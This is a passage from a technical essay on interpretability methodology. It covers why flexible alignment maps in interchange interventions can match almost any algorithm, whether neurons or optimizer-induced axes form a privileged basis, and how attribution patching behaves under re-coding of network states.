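The general proof does this layer by layer. Because there are countably many states to label and uncountably many real numbers, every state can get a label in which each coordinate is unique to that state. The spare coordinate preserves the information from the base run. Networks are continuous, so any state that clearly produces an answer is surrounded by a region of states that produce the same answer, and some of these are always unused. The fifth assumption is necessary because the map can't be chosen freely when there is no intervention. In the toy example, the pairs (k, k) have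 to stand for the network's ordinary states.

Requiring the map to be smooth doesn't rule out the construction when there are finitely many inputs and at least two coordinates, because a smooth invertible map can then move any finite set of points to any other set of the same size.

This does not affect the results of whole-site patching, which uses no alignment map. The theorem undermines the further claim that some part of a state holds a particular variable of a particular algorithm.

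### What trained maps can fit

Proving that such a map exists doesn't show whether training can find it. Sutter and colleagues tested this with three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the state as it is, so the search is only over sets of neurons. The linear map is an orthogonal matrix, as in the original DAS experiments. The non-linear map is a reversible residual network (RevNet), a neural network whose input can always be recovered from its output. A deeper or wider RevNet gives a more complex map.

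Their main task, taken from the original DAS experiments, was to decide whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation. The network had three hidden layers of 16 neurons and answered more than 99% of cases correctly. They trained each map on 1.28 million interventions and tested it on 10,000 others. One candidate algorithm computes whether the objects in each pair are equal and then compares the results. Another computes and stores only the first equality. With a RevNet as the map, the IIA for both algorithms was close to perfect in all three layers. With linear maps, it fell substantially in the third layer, which on its own would look like evidence about where the network stores these variables.

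The RevNets also reached an IIA of over 80% on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about the task. As training went on, simpler and simpler maps reached high scores.

A third algorithm copies the first object to a variable and computes everything else in one step. Its IIA stayed around 50% with every kind of map. A RevNet trained on the full training set didn't get above 55% even on the examples it had trained on, but with only 1,000 training examples it reached over 99% on those examples. Sutter and colleagues think the RevNet was too small to represent the map that the theorem describes.

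They then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on completing sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The candidate algorithm chooses between the two names using one inner variable, which records whether they come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but a RevNet applied to the middle layer reached a perfect IIA on randomly initialized models of every size. It also partly aligned the algorithm with the fully trained 31-million and 70-million-parameter models, which fail the task, though with lower accuracy than at initialization. The researchers suggest that late in training, the states of these small models come to vary along only a few directions, which makes the necessary information harder to reach.

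The theorem doesn't explain how a model that fails a task can match an algorithm that solves it, because it assumes that the network solves the task. The map had probably, in effect, learned the task itself. Every example in these tests included an intervention, so the map always had a chance to put the model into a state that gave the right answer.

The largest model started to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer RevNet had near-perfect IIA at every step, including before training. RevNets with one or two layers reached that level only later in training, and the linear map came close only in the fully trained model. The linear map's score followed the model's accuracy more closely than the RevNets' scores did, but sometimes exceeded it, so even a linear map may compute part of the task itself. Across five training seeds of this model, most RevNet alignments were perfect,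 although the researchers couldn't find one for one seed.

Probably the most telling experiment used networks whose algorithm was known. Sutter and colleagues chose a logical formula that can be computed as "(A and B) or (B and C)" or as "B and (A or C)". They trained some networks to store the intermediate results of the first algorithm in particular neurons, and others to store those of the second. With linear maps, the algorithm a network was trained on scored higher. In networks trained on the first, that algorithm had an essentially perfect IIA and the second had around 0.75. In networks trained on the second, that algorithm had a perfect IIA and the first had around 0.65. With RevNets, the difference almost vanished in the first kind of network and vanished completely in the second, where both algorithms scored perfectly.

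So with a flexible enough map, IIA could not identify the algorithm that the researchers had trained into the network. The success of the linear maps is weaker evidence, because the training had placed the variables in individual neurons, where a linear map can easily find them. It doesn't show whether linear maps would find the right algorithm in a network that stores its variables differently.

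### Many explanations without any re-coding

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that sticking to individual neurons doesn't give a unique explanation either. They trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example computes XOR (true if exactly one of two inputs is true) with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

They first listed the network's circuits, meaning subsets of its neurons and connections, and ran each circuit with everything else removed. Eighty-five of them computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they looked for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate consistent with its activations, and found 535.8 on average. They then started from two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables with perfect IIA. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm.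 Multiple circuits, interpretations, algorithms and locations therefore fit the same network.

Increasing the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect algorithm matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

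Some of this may be harmless, since matches in two layers can both be correct if one layer computes a variable and passes it to the next. Two different algorithms that both have perfect IIA in the same network are harder to dismiss. These networks are also tiny, and nobody can run the same search on a language model. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why.

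In Sutter and colleagues' theorem, every algorithm that solves the task fits the network when the maps are unrestricted. Using neurons as the fixed coordinates rules out some of these algorithms, which makes the search informative, but many still pass, so the result doesn't identify a single explanation.

Méloux and colleagues say one could accept several explanations at once if each predicts what a network does and lets people control it. Classical mechanics, for example, has long had two formulations that give the same predictions. In the terms of Joshi and colleagues, the evidence then identifies a class of explanations rather than a single one. Preferring the simplest explanation isn't enough for those who want only one, because sparsity didn't single one out in these experiments.

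### Limiting the map

The obvious remedy is to limit the alignment map's complexity. The dilemma in Sutter and colleagues' title is that linear maps may miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly, while maps flexible enough to find those variables can fit almost anything. They see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

Interpretability researchers have had this argument before about probes. A probe is a small model trained to predict a property of the input from a network's hidden states, and a powerful probe can succeed by memorizing instead of extracting what the network encodes. Researchers proposed measuring how much a probe can memorize, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, or counting how many bits it takes to describe the probe and its errors. Sutter and colleagues say researchers never settled the debate, and advise deciding case by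 case. They suggest using linear maps if there is reason to think a network encodes a variable linearly.

Limiting the allowed maps can make the results somewhat informative again, even if nobody can say exactly where the limit should be. A randomly initialized copy of the network is a useful control. An eight-layer RevNet scores about equally well on the random and the trained 410-million-parameter model, so its score is almost no evidence of what the model learned in training. A linear map scores much better on the trained model than on the random one, and that difference needs an explanation.

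This remedy brings back a preferred class of coordinates, because a map's complexity depends on the coordinates it starts from. In the earlier example, the identity map is enough to isolate h₂ in the original network. After (h₁, h₂) is re-coded as (h₁³, h₂ + h₁²), the map has to undo the cube and the square, which no linear map can do. A researcher who allows only linear maps would find the variable in the original network but could miss it in the re-coded one, though both compute the same function.

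For transformers, the preference for linear maps isn't arbitrary, because the weights can absorb only linear or affine re-codings at the usual sites, and composing two linear maps gives another linear map. But then the limit comes from the architecture, and the claim is no longer invariant under every invertible map.

Restricting the maps to linear ones does not guarantee that a match is genuine either. In a follow-up, *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one neuron to an ordinary English language model. The neuron records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine, and no other part of the model uses it. A linear map can combine this neuron with the direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Swapping values along the combined direction makes the subject's gender appear to control the verb's number, as if the model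 followed a rule that "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". They also found such features in real models by running DAS with linear maps on a grammatical agreement task and on two-digit addition. They conclude that a high IIA is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation, even with linear maps or rotations.

### Testing the map on new inputs

Another reply is that the theorem guarantees only that a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that a learned map would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues make this point themselves and call the map in their proof a form of extreme overfitting.

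The difficulty of learning such maps is a weak defense on its own, because the RevNets did learn maps that worked on interventions they hadn't seen, including on random networks. In the main experiments with Pythia, however, the same names appeared in the training and test data, though no sentence appeared in both. With separate sets of names, even complex maps could no longer align the randomly initialized 410-million-parameter model. In the trained model, a RevNet still reached a perfect IIA on the new names, and a linear map did reasonably well.

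This is good evidence that the map for the random model depended on particular names, while the map for the trained model used something more general. It makes the finding informative again without requiring in advance that the map be linear. But it doesn't show which algorithm a network uses. In the experiment with the logical formula, the RevNets matched both algorithms on new test inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. A harder split might have distinguished the algorithms, but nobody reports having tried one.

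Testing on held-out names does not entirely avoid preferred coordinates. Under the theorem's assumptions, some map works on all inputs, including every new name, so a failure on new names shows only that this learner didn't find such a map from these examples. Whether a learner finds one depends on the coordinates used to represent the states. If somebody scrambled the trained model's states with a complicated invertible map and made the later layers unscramble them, the RevNet would also have to learn the unscrambling, and it might well fail on the new names. Held-out tests therefore favor coordinates from which a given learner generalizes, instead of imposing a fixed rule about coordinates.

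### Accepting the theorem

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept Sutter and colleagues' theorem but deny that it is fatal. They place it in an older philosophical debate. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if implementing a computation only requires some mapping from physical states to computational ones, then almost any object implements almost any computation. David Chalmers and others replied that the mapping must also respect cause and effect among the system's parts. The theorem shows that even this requirement doesn't rule out such trivial implementations if the mapping can be any invertible function.

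Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem with two circuits for the task with two pairs of objects. The first computes whether the first pair matches (B₁) and whether the second pair matches (B₂), then compares the two. The second also computes whether the first pair matches (D₁), but it computes the final answer (D₂) directly from all four objects, without using D₁, and outputs it. It has no component for whether the second pair matches. However, B₂ is 1 exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal, so an invertible translation turns the second circuit into the first. Setting B₁ to 1 while leaving B₂ alone then means fixing D₁ at 1 and making D₂ depend only on the second pair.

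They are inclined to say that the second circuit implements the first, because the translation tells us exactly how to manipulate the second circuit to get any result that the first one predicts. If explaining something means knowing what would happen under interventions, the translation provides everything an explanation needs. They resolve this problem by distinguishing between implementing an algorithm and being explained by it. Researchers usually want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after more training, rather than understand only one fixed set of inputs and outputs. An algorithm explains a system well if it helps to predict that behavior.

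Suppose a child can do the task with shapes and faces. If the child really compares each pair and then compares the results, we should expect the same method to work with arrows pointing up and down, as long as the child can tell the arrows apart. If the child matches the algorithm only through a contrived translation, we have no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues say such predictions are reliable only if the algorithm's variables correspond to things native to how the system works. They cite research in which variables located with linear maps helped predict a language model's behavior on variants of a task.

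They may overstate how hard it is to find the contrived translations. They say that even reversible networks (RevNets) could not learn these translations in Sutter and colleagues' experiments. That was true for the algorithm that copies the first object, but RevNets often reached perfect or near-perfect IIA for the other algorithms. The reply doesn't depend on how hard the translations are to learn, because one that is easy to learn can still be useless for prediction.

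Of the replies, this one restores the most content, and it also brings back preferred coordinates most explicitly, through the word "native". But the preference doesn't have to be a permanent assumption about linearity, because researchers can test whether a set of coordinates supports correct predictions about new inputs. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions to differ between brains and artificial networks, and from one set of tasks to another.

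## The view that some coordinates are real structure

Geiger and colleagues call some variables native to a network, which assumes that the network has coordinates of its own. Many interpretability researchers think it does, at least at some sites. If they are right, requiring invariance under every invertible map removes arbitrary choices of notation, but also facts about how engineers built the network and how training shaped it.

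### What an elementwise nonlinearity singles out

The clearest case is a layer of neurons that applies ReLU to each coordinate of a vector z. Suppose we want to multiply z by an invertible matrix A before the ReLU and undo the change with another matrix afterwards. This works only if some matrix B satisfies ReLU(Az) = B·ReLU(z) for every z. To see which matrices A qualify, let eᵢ be the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and let aᵢ be the i-th column of A.

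1. For z = −eᵢ the right side is zero, so −aᵢ has no positive entries. A therefore has no negative entries.
2. For z = eᵢ the left side is aᵢ, so B has the same columns as A.
3. For z = eᵢ − eⱼ the right side is aᵢ and the left side is ReLU(aᵢ − aⱼ). In any row where aᵢ is positive, aⱼ must then be zero.

Each row of A has exactly one positive entry, and since A is invertible, so does each column. Such a matrix can reorder the neurons and rescale them by positive factors, but it can't mix them.

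Rotating activations before a ReLU can erase differences that the ReLU would otherwise preserve. The vectors (1, −1) and (2, −2) pass through ReLU as (1, 0) and (2, 0). If we first rotate them by 45 degrees, they become (0, −1.41) and (0, −2.83), and ReLU turns both into (0, 0). No later weights can recover the difference. We can still describe the original layer in rotated coordinates by rotating back, applying ReLU and rotating forward again, which gives the map x ↦ Q·ReLU(Qᵀx). But each output coordinate of this map depends on several input coordinates, so the network no longer has the same architecture.

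Individual neurons can even be detectable in the input-output function. The graph of y = 2·ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(3x − 1), the earlier rescaling example, bends at x = −1, where its slope changes from 0 to 2, and at x = 1/3, where it changes from 2 to −1. Each bend comes from one neuron, and rescaling that neuron changes neither the bend's position nor the change in slope. For some ReLU architectures, mathematicians have proved that the function determines the weights up to reordering and rescaling of neurons, apart from exceptional weight settings.

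The exceptions may matter in practice. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so the two neurons cannot be identified from the linear function they produce together. Trained networks may be close to such parameter settings, since one can often delete many of their neurons with little effect on performance, and Bushnaq and colleagues expected training to favor redundancy. The argument from architecture is therefore strongest for neurons that are not redundant.

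### What unrestricted freedom discards

Near a particular input, the Jacobian matrix J approximates how small changes in one layer's state change the next layer's state. If we re-code both layers, J becomes BJA⁻¹, where A and B are the linear parts of the two re-codings. If we can choose any invertible A and B, we can turn J into any other matrix of the same shape and rank, including one with ones on part of the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. We can therefore always make the connections between these layers look this sparse near that input, so sparsity in freely chosen coordinates is not evidence about the network. The only local fact that doesn't depend on the re-codings is the rank of J, which is the number of independent directions of change that reach the next layer.

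Relabeling also preserves some facts about the whole map. It can't change how many states lead to each result, as the earlier example with two stored copies of an input showed. Smooth re-codings also preserve topology, such as whether the states that lead to one result form a single loop or two. But we learn little from these facts. We can know how much passes between two layers, such as 22 directions out of 512, without knowing what information those directions carry.

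Some researchers still want the freedom to choose coordinates, because neither single neurons nor directions in the state are obviously the right units. Even they often accept that something has to restrict the permitted maps, which raises the question of where the restriction comes from.

One possible source of preferred coordinates is the data. The first weight matrix of a transformer can mix the coordinates within a token, but the token positions remain separate. Likewise, a convolutional image network, which applies the same small filter all over a picture, roughly preserves the location of things in the picture. Random initialization is a less likely source because it usually draws weights from a Gaussian distribution with no preferred direction. The architecture supplies the neurons as preferred coordinates. The optimizer, the rule that updates the weights during training, is a less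 obvious source, but it matters even where the architecture doesn't favor any coordinates.

### Adam and the axes of the residual stream

No elementwise nonlinearity acts on the residual stream, so its individual coordinates should have no special role. Axes that do have a special role are called a privileged basis. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah tried to explain why trained models have one anyway in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023). Tim Dettmers had found that a few coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other. If features lay in random directions, large values would instead spread across all the coordinates.

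In a model with 200 million parameters, Elhage and colleagues found 20 to 60 outlier coordinates out of 1,280 in a typical layer. They also measured kurtosis, which is more general. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the coordinates' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance, and it equals 3 for a bell curve. A vector with 1,000 coordinates, only one of them nonzero, has a kurtosis of about 1,000, and a random rotation reduces it to about 3. The kurtosis of the model's states was far above 3, and it also fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

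Elhage and colleagues then ruled out two explanations for the outliers. Replacing LayerNorm with a version that has no preferred axes left the outliers in place. Rotating the trained model barely changed its loss, so the model did not depend on how computers round numbers along each axis. They also trained new models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. With one shared rotation, the outliers appeared in the coordinates the layers used for computing, and the stream had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. With a different rotation at every read and write, the outliers nearly vanished. Both models learned as well as the ordinary one, so transformers do not need preferred axes. They suspected that the optimizer, Adam, caused the outliers, but had not proved it.

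Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 4). Gradient descent takes a step proportional to (3, 4), whereas Adam's first step is proportional to (1, 1). If the coordinates are rotated so that the gradient becomes (5, 0), the gradient descent step still points along (3, 4) when rotated back. Adam's step becomes proportional to (1, 0), which rotates back to (0.6, 0.8) rather than the direction of (1, 1).

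Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, proves that an update rule applying a fixed function to each gradient entry separately can commute with all rotations only if that function is linear. Gradient descent commutes with all rotations, as does Muon, a newer optimizer that works on whole weight matrices. Adam commutes only with reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates. A ReLU layer cannot be freely rotated for a similar reason, since ReLU is a nonlinear function applied to each coordinate separately.

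Singh also trained copies of a transformer that initially differed only by a rotation inside each attention head, so they started out computing the same function. Under gradient descent, the copies kept computing the same function, apart from tiny numerical errors. Under Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their combined query-key matrices were 56% apart. So the choice of coordinates affected what the heads learned under Adam, even though it had no effect on the initial function.

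There is now strong evidence that Adam causes the outliers. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 models with several optimizers. Kurtosis reached 140 with Adam and 70 with RMSProp, which also rescales each weight's gradient separately, but stayed near 3 with stochastic gradient descent. This comparison is imperfect on its own because the model trained with gradient descent learned most slowly and predicted worst. They therefore built OrthoAdam, which applies fixed orthogonal matrices to the gradients so that Adam computes its averages in different coordinates from the weights. OrthoAdam removed the outliers without reducing performance, which is hard to explain unless Adam's choice of coordinates caused them.

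Kaul and colleagues suspect that the outliers don't correspond to any meaningful feature of the input, since the same coordinates stand out whatever the text. But the outliers have practical consequences when a model's weights are rounded. Rounding the weights of GPT2-Medium to four bits raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.8 to 2,435. In a model of the same size trained with OrthoAdam and a modified softmax, perplexity rose only from 16.3 to 17.1. Rounding is another elementwise nonlinearity, because it acts on each number separately. Two rotated copies of a model that behave identically at full precision can therefore behave differently once rounded.

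### Neurons as units of explanation

An axis can be special to the architecture and still be useless for understanding the network. For years most researchers thought neurons were like this, because a single neuron often responds to unrelated inputs. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons packs several unrelated concepts into each neuron. Researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders to find better directions. In 2026 several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early.

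Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model, adds the token "John" both when the text is about the password cracker John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel, even though these inputs have little in common.

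Shone and Dunlap tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were still spread across neurons, so making a model get one wrong usually required changing many of them, although those neurons generally represented related concepts. A neuron can therefore be a good unit and still be too small for patching it alone to reveal much.

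A companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), reports that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did.

Cammarata makes a broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. The essay counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as two "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Many neurons that look like mixtures seem to have started with one job and expanded from it. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters.

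Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, an image classifier that had supplied some of the best-known evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. In a version with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, 99 to 100% were easy to interpret. This weakens the idea that the original network had to mix concepts because it had too few neurons. The 90% figure is less certain because, as Cammarata says, it depends on the cutoff for weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

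Those judgments are weak evidence in any argument about coordinates, because a determined researcher might find a plausible description for many directions. Sparsity is better evidence. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those subnetworks to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. In randomly rotated coordinates, the activations would follow a bell curve regardless of their original distribution, and the strongest 7.8% would hold only about 38% of the vector's squared length. Setting the rest to zero would probably raise the loss much more.

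Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Given a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. For strong activations, using activity predicted from the description undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.

Comparisons with learned directions also support the neuron axes. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders. According to Africa's (2026) summary of Cammarata's essay, in *David Africa's Shortform*, sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of existing neurons, even though they can learn other directions.

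The extent of the sparsity is disputed. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that the companion paper's sparsity figures come from a single model. The reply tests 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. This doesn't undermine the claim that neuron axes are special, but it does make a complete explanation of a large model's answer much longer, even if every neuron in it has one clear job.

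### Independently trained models

The strongest evidence that coordinates are arbitrary is about the residual stream. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports that independently trained transformers appear to hold similar information in coordinates that differ by a nearly random rotation.

McCann used small transformers trained to track nested brackets of three types, and Pythia-70m, a language model. The bracket models had two layers, 104,448 parameters and a 64-dimensional residual stream. Five of them shared the same frozen input and output weights, while another five shared no weights. Pythia-70m has a 512-dimensional residual stream, and nine separately trained versions of it are public.

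McCann ran each pair of models on the same text and computed the orthogonal matrix R that best maps one model's states onto the other's. A sparse autoencoder trained on one Pythia model did worse than a constant guess on another model's states from the third layer onward. After one rotation, it explained 85 to 99% of the variance.

McCann reports three tests of whether R is random:

- *Distance from no rotation.* A random rotation of 512 coordinates should lie at a distance of √(2 × 512) = 32.00 from the identity matrix. The average was 31.99.
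- *Eigenvalues.* Their distribution was indistinguishable from that of random rotations.
- *Distance from the nearest reordering.* This was 29.6, about what one would expect for a random matrix.

Only the last of these tests has much bearing on privileged axes. Suppose two models had identical axes in a different order. A random reordering leaves about one coordinate in place, so its distance from the identity is about √(2 × 511) = 31.97, and its eigenvalues are also spread almost evenly around the circle. The first two tests would therefore barely detect that the axes matched, but the third would, because the distance to the nearest reordering would be zero, or about 22.6 if half the axes also had their signs flipped. The measured distance is 29.6, so the axes of these models do not match one to one.

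That is good evidence against expecting coordinate 37 of the stream to mean the same thing in another model, but weaker evidence that the models are rotated copies of each other. In the small transformers, the autoencoder explained 94 to 98% of the variance even for random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real states, so good reconstruction mostly shows that R lines up the directions of high variance. When McCann compared how strongly individual features fired in different Pythia models, the average correlation rose from at most 0.08 before rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 after. In the small models with shared input and output weights, the effects of removing components in one model only moderately predicted the effects in another, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.69.

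One result is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. Before any rotation was applied, over 99% of the features in one Pythia autoencoder at intermediate layers had a counterpart in another model's autoencoder with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the average best match was above 0.9. A random rotation would scramble both the directions the autoencoders write in and the directions they read from, yet McCann concludes that only the first set agrees. Among 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions, the closest to a given direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.2 with it. Something else must have produced the match, perhaps a shared starting point for training the autoencoders. The computation of R doesn't depend on the autoencoders, so this result doesn't undermine the test against reorderings.

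McCann tested no model larger than 71 million parameters, and the models in each comparison had the same architecture. The results also do not contradict those on neurons, because the axes of the residual stream can be arbitrary even if the neurons that read from it and write to it are not.

### Invariant and equivariant results

Part of the remaining conflict comes from confusing two requirements, invariance and equivariance. An invariant result stays the same when the coordinates change, while an equivariant result changes in a way that the change of coordinates fully determines. For example, when we rotate a map, the length of an arrow drawn on it is invariant and the arrow's direction is equivariant.

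Interpretability claims often combine equivariant and invariant quantities. Suppose a neuron adds w = (3, 4) to the final state and a token's unembedding row is u = (1, 2). Ignoring the final normalization, the neuron raises the token's logit by 3 + 8 = 11. Rotating the residual stream by 90 degrees turns these vectors into (−4, 3) and (−2, 1), but the contribution is still 8 + 3 = 11. The neuron's output vector is equivariant, and its effect on the logit is invariant. The finding that a neuron's output keeps its meaning across layers also survives rotation, because the same rotation must apply at every layer.

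A privileged basis can also be equivariant if the network's operations determine it. In two dimensions, ReLU is linear within each quadrant and bends along the axes. In rotated coordinates, where the layer is x ↦ Q·ReLU(Qᵀx), the bends lie along the rotated axes. Someone with only the rotated description could find these bends and recover the neurons. The rule "use the directions on which the nonlinearity acts separately" therefore identifies the same neurons in both descriptions, although "use the first coordinate" does not. In the earlier two-unit example, patching the first coordinate gave 7 originally and 12 after a rotation. Patching the rotated direction that corresponds to the original first unit gives 7 again.

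Researchers who demand invariance can therefore still use neurons, as long as they define them by what the network does rather than by where a computer stores the numbers. A claim fails the invariance test if its coordinates come only from storage order, or from a choice the researcher made and did not carry over to the new coordinates.

The outlier axes in the residual stream are a harder case. After a rotation, the states are still unusually large along certain directions, and we can define those directions by that size. But we can't tell from the running network that they used to be coordinate axes. To state that fact equivariantly, we have to include Adam in the system and rotate its averages too. Adam's elementwise operations then identify the axes just as ReLU identifies neurons.

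### Which changes a claim should survive

The remaining disagreement is about what counts as part of the system, which determines the transformations under which a claim should hold. If a claim about the residual stream concerns only the outputs of a trained model with RMSNorm, it should hold under every rotation. A claim about a ReLU layer need only hold when the units are reordered or rescaled by positive factors. Rotated copies of a model will diverge when trained further with Adam, so a claim about that training can depend on the choice of axes, though not on their order or signs. An outlier count is therefore a legitimate finding about further training with Adam, but it is an artifact of the chosen axes if the claim concerns only the RMSNorm model's outputs.

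The architecture's own symmetry group is a reasonable default because researchers can check it and didn't choose it to suit their results, but it ties the explanation to one implementation. Gated neurons and ReLU neurons permit different rescalings, so a claim can be invariant under one network's group and have no exact counterpart in another network that behaves the same. The group also distinguishes a network that uses one of two identical copies from one that averages them. People need that distinction to edit the network, but anyone who wants to explain the behavior itself will think a group that preserves it is too small.

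How far a claim can rely on one model's coordinates depends partly on its purpose. A claim meant to apply to a separately trained model has to hold despite at least the differences that training runs produce. McCann tested steering vectors, which push a model's states in a chosen direction. Vectors made on one Pythia model and added unchanged to another disturbed the second model's outputs 1.8 to 10 times as much as the first's. McCann recommends rotating such a vector into the new model's coordinates before using it. A vector that will only steer the model it came from doesn't need to work in other coordinates.

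## Whether gradient approximations to patching keep the invariance

Researchers rarely patch every site in a large model, because each site needs its own run. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports that Chinchilla 70B has about 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates the separate effect of patching each site, for all sites at once. It needs two forward passes, one on each of the two prompts being compared, and one backward pass, which computes how the output responds to a small change in every internal value. Many claims about which components matter therefore start from gradients, but the proof that whole-site patching is invariant doesn't cover them.

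### Why affine changes cancel

Let F(h) be the output of the base run when the site holds the state h and everything that bypasses the site keeps its base value. Patching has the effect F(h_s) − F(h_b). Attribution patching replaces F with its tangent at the base state:

estimate = ∇F(h_b)ᵀ(h_s − h_b)

The earlier network outputs h₁h₂ + r. With base state (1, 2), source state (3, 5) and r = 10, patching raises the output from 12 to 25, an effect of 13. The gradient at the base state is (2, 1) and the change in the state is (2, 3), so the estimated effect is 4 + 3 = 7.

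Now re-code the site with any affine map h′ = Ah + c, where A is invertible:

1. The change in the state becomes A(h_s − h_b), since the shift c cancels.
2. The later layers now start by applying A⁻¹ to h′ − c. By the chain rule, the gradient becomes the inverse transpose of A times the old gradient.
3. In the product of the two, A⁻¹ meets A and both disappear, which leaves the old estimate.

For example, if we stretch the first coordinate by a factor of 3, the change becomes (6, 3), the gradient becomes (2/3, 1), and the estimate is still 4 + 3 = 7. This is still 6 less than the true effect, so an invariant estimate can be inaccurate.

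A transformer's weights can absorb only linear or affine re-codings at the usual sites. Attribution patching of a whole site therefore keeps the invariance that real patching has under the architecture's own symmetry group, and gives the same score in every equivalent copy of the transformer.

### Cubes, logarithms and the choice of site

The cancellation fails for nonlinear maps. Suppose a site holds one positive number h, the network outputs h, the base value is 1 and the source value is 3. Patching changes the output by 2 in any coordinates. Attribution patching also gives 2 if the site stores h. If the site stores h³, the stored value changes by 26 and the gradient at the base value is 1/3, so the estimate is about 8.67. If the site stores log h, the stored value changes by log 3 and the gradient is 1, so the estimate is about 1.10.

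The three estimates agree better for smaller patches. With a source value of 1.1, they are 0.100, 0.110 and 0.095. A nonlinear map bends the path between the two states, but this changes the estimate only to second order in the size of the patch.

A transformer's weights can't absorb such maps, but transformers contain fixed nonlinear functions, and the researcher chooses whether to patch before or after them. If a value is used only as the input to a ReLU, copying the source value before the ReLU has the same effect as copying it after. With a base value of −1 and a source value of 2, the ReLU's output rises from 0 to 2 either way. Attribution patching estimates this change as 2 when applied after the ReLU, but as 0 when applied before it, because the gradient there is zero. For this reason, Kramár and colleagues patch neurons after the activation function. They note that this choice doesn't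 change the result of a real intervention but makes the function that attribution patching approximates more linear.

This gives researchers a test that takes little compute, because one backward pass provides the gradients on both sides of the function. If the two estimates differ, at least one is wrong. Both can be wrong even when they agree, because they share any error that arises further downstream.

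Normalization can hide an effect in the same way. Let the base state be (1, 0) and the source state (0, 1), and let the output be the first coordinate after dividing the state by its length. The true effect is −1, but the gradient at the base state is zero, because changing the state's length doesn't change the output and, to first order, neither does rotating it. Nanda recommended treating the length as a constant when computing the gradient. Here that gives exactly −1, because the two states have the same length.

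### Queries and keys in AtP\*

Attention has a similar problem. If only one key changes, the head's weight on that token is a sigmoid function of the score (the dot product of query and key), and a sigmoid is almost flat when the weight is near 0 or 1. Suppose the score falls from 6 to −2, so the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, and the output is 5 times the weight. The true effect is −4.39, but attribution patching at the score gives −0.10, because the output's gradient with respect to the score is only 0.012 at a score of 6.

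Kramár and colleagues found many such misses among queries and keys in Pythia language models. Their improved method, AtP\*, treats these sites separately:

1. For a query, combine the source run's query with the base run's keys and compute the attention weights that result. For a key, swap in the source run's key and recompute the weights of every query that can read it.
2. Subtract the base run's attention weights.
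3. Multiply the difference by the gradient of the output with respect to the attention weights.

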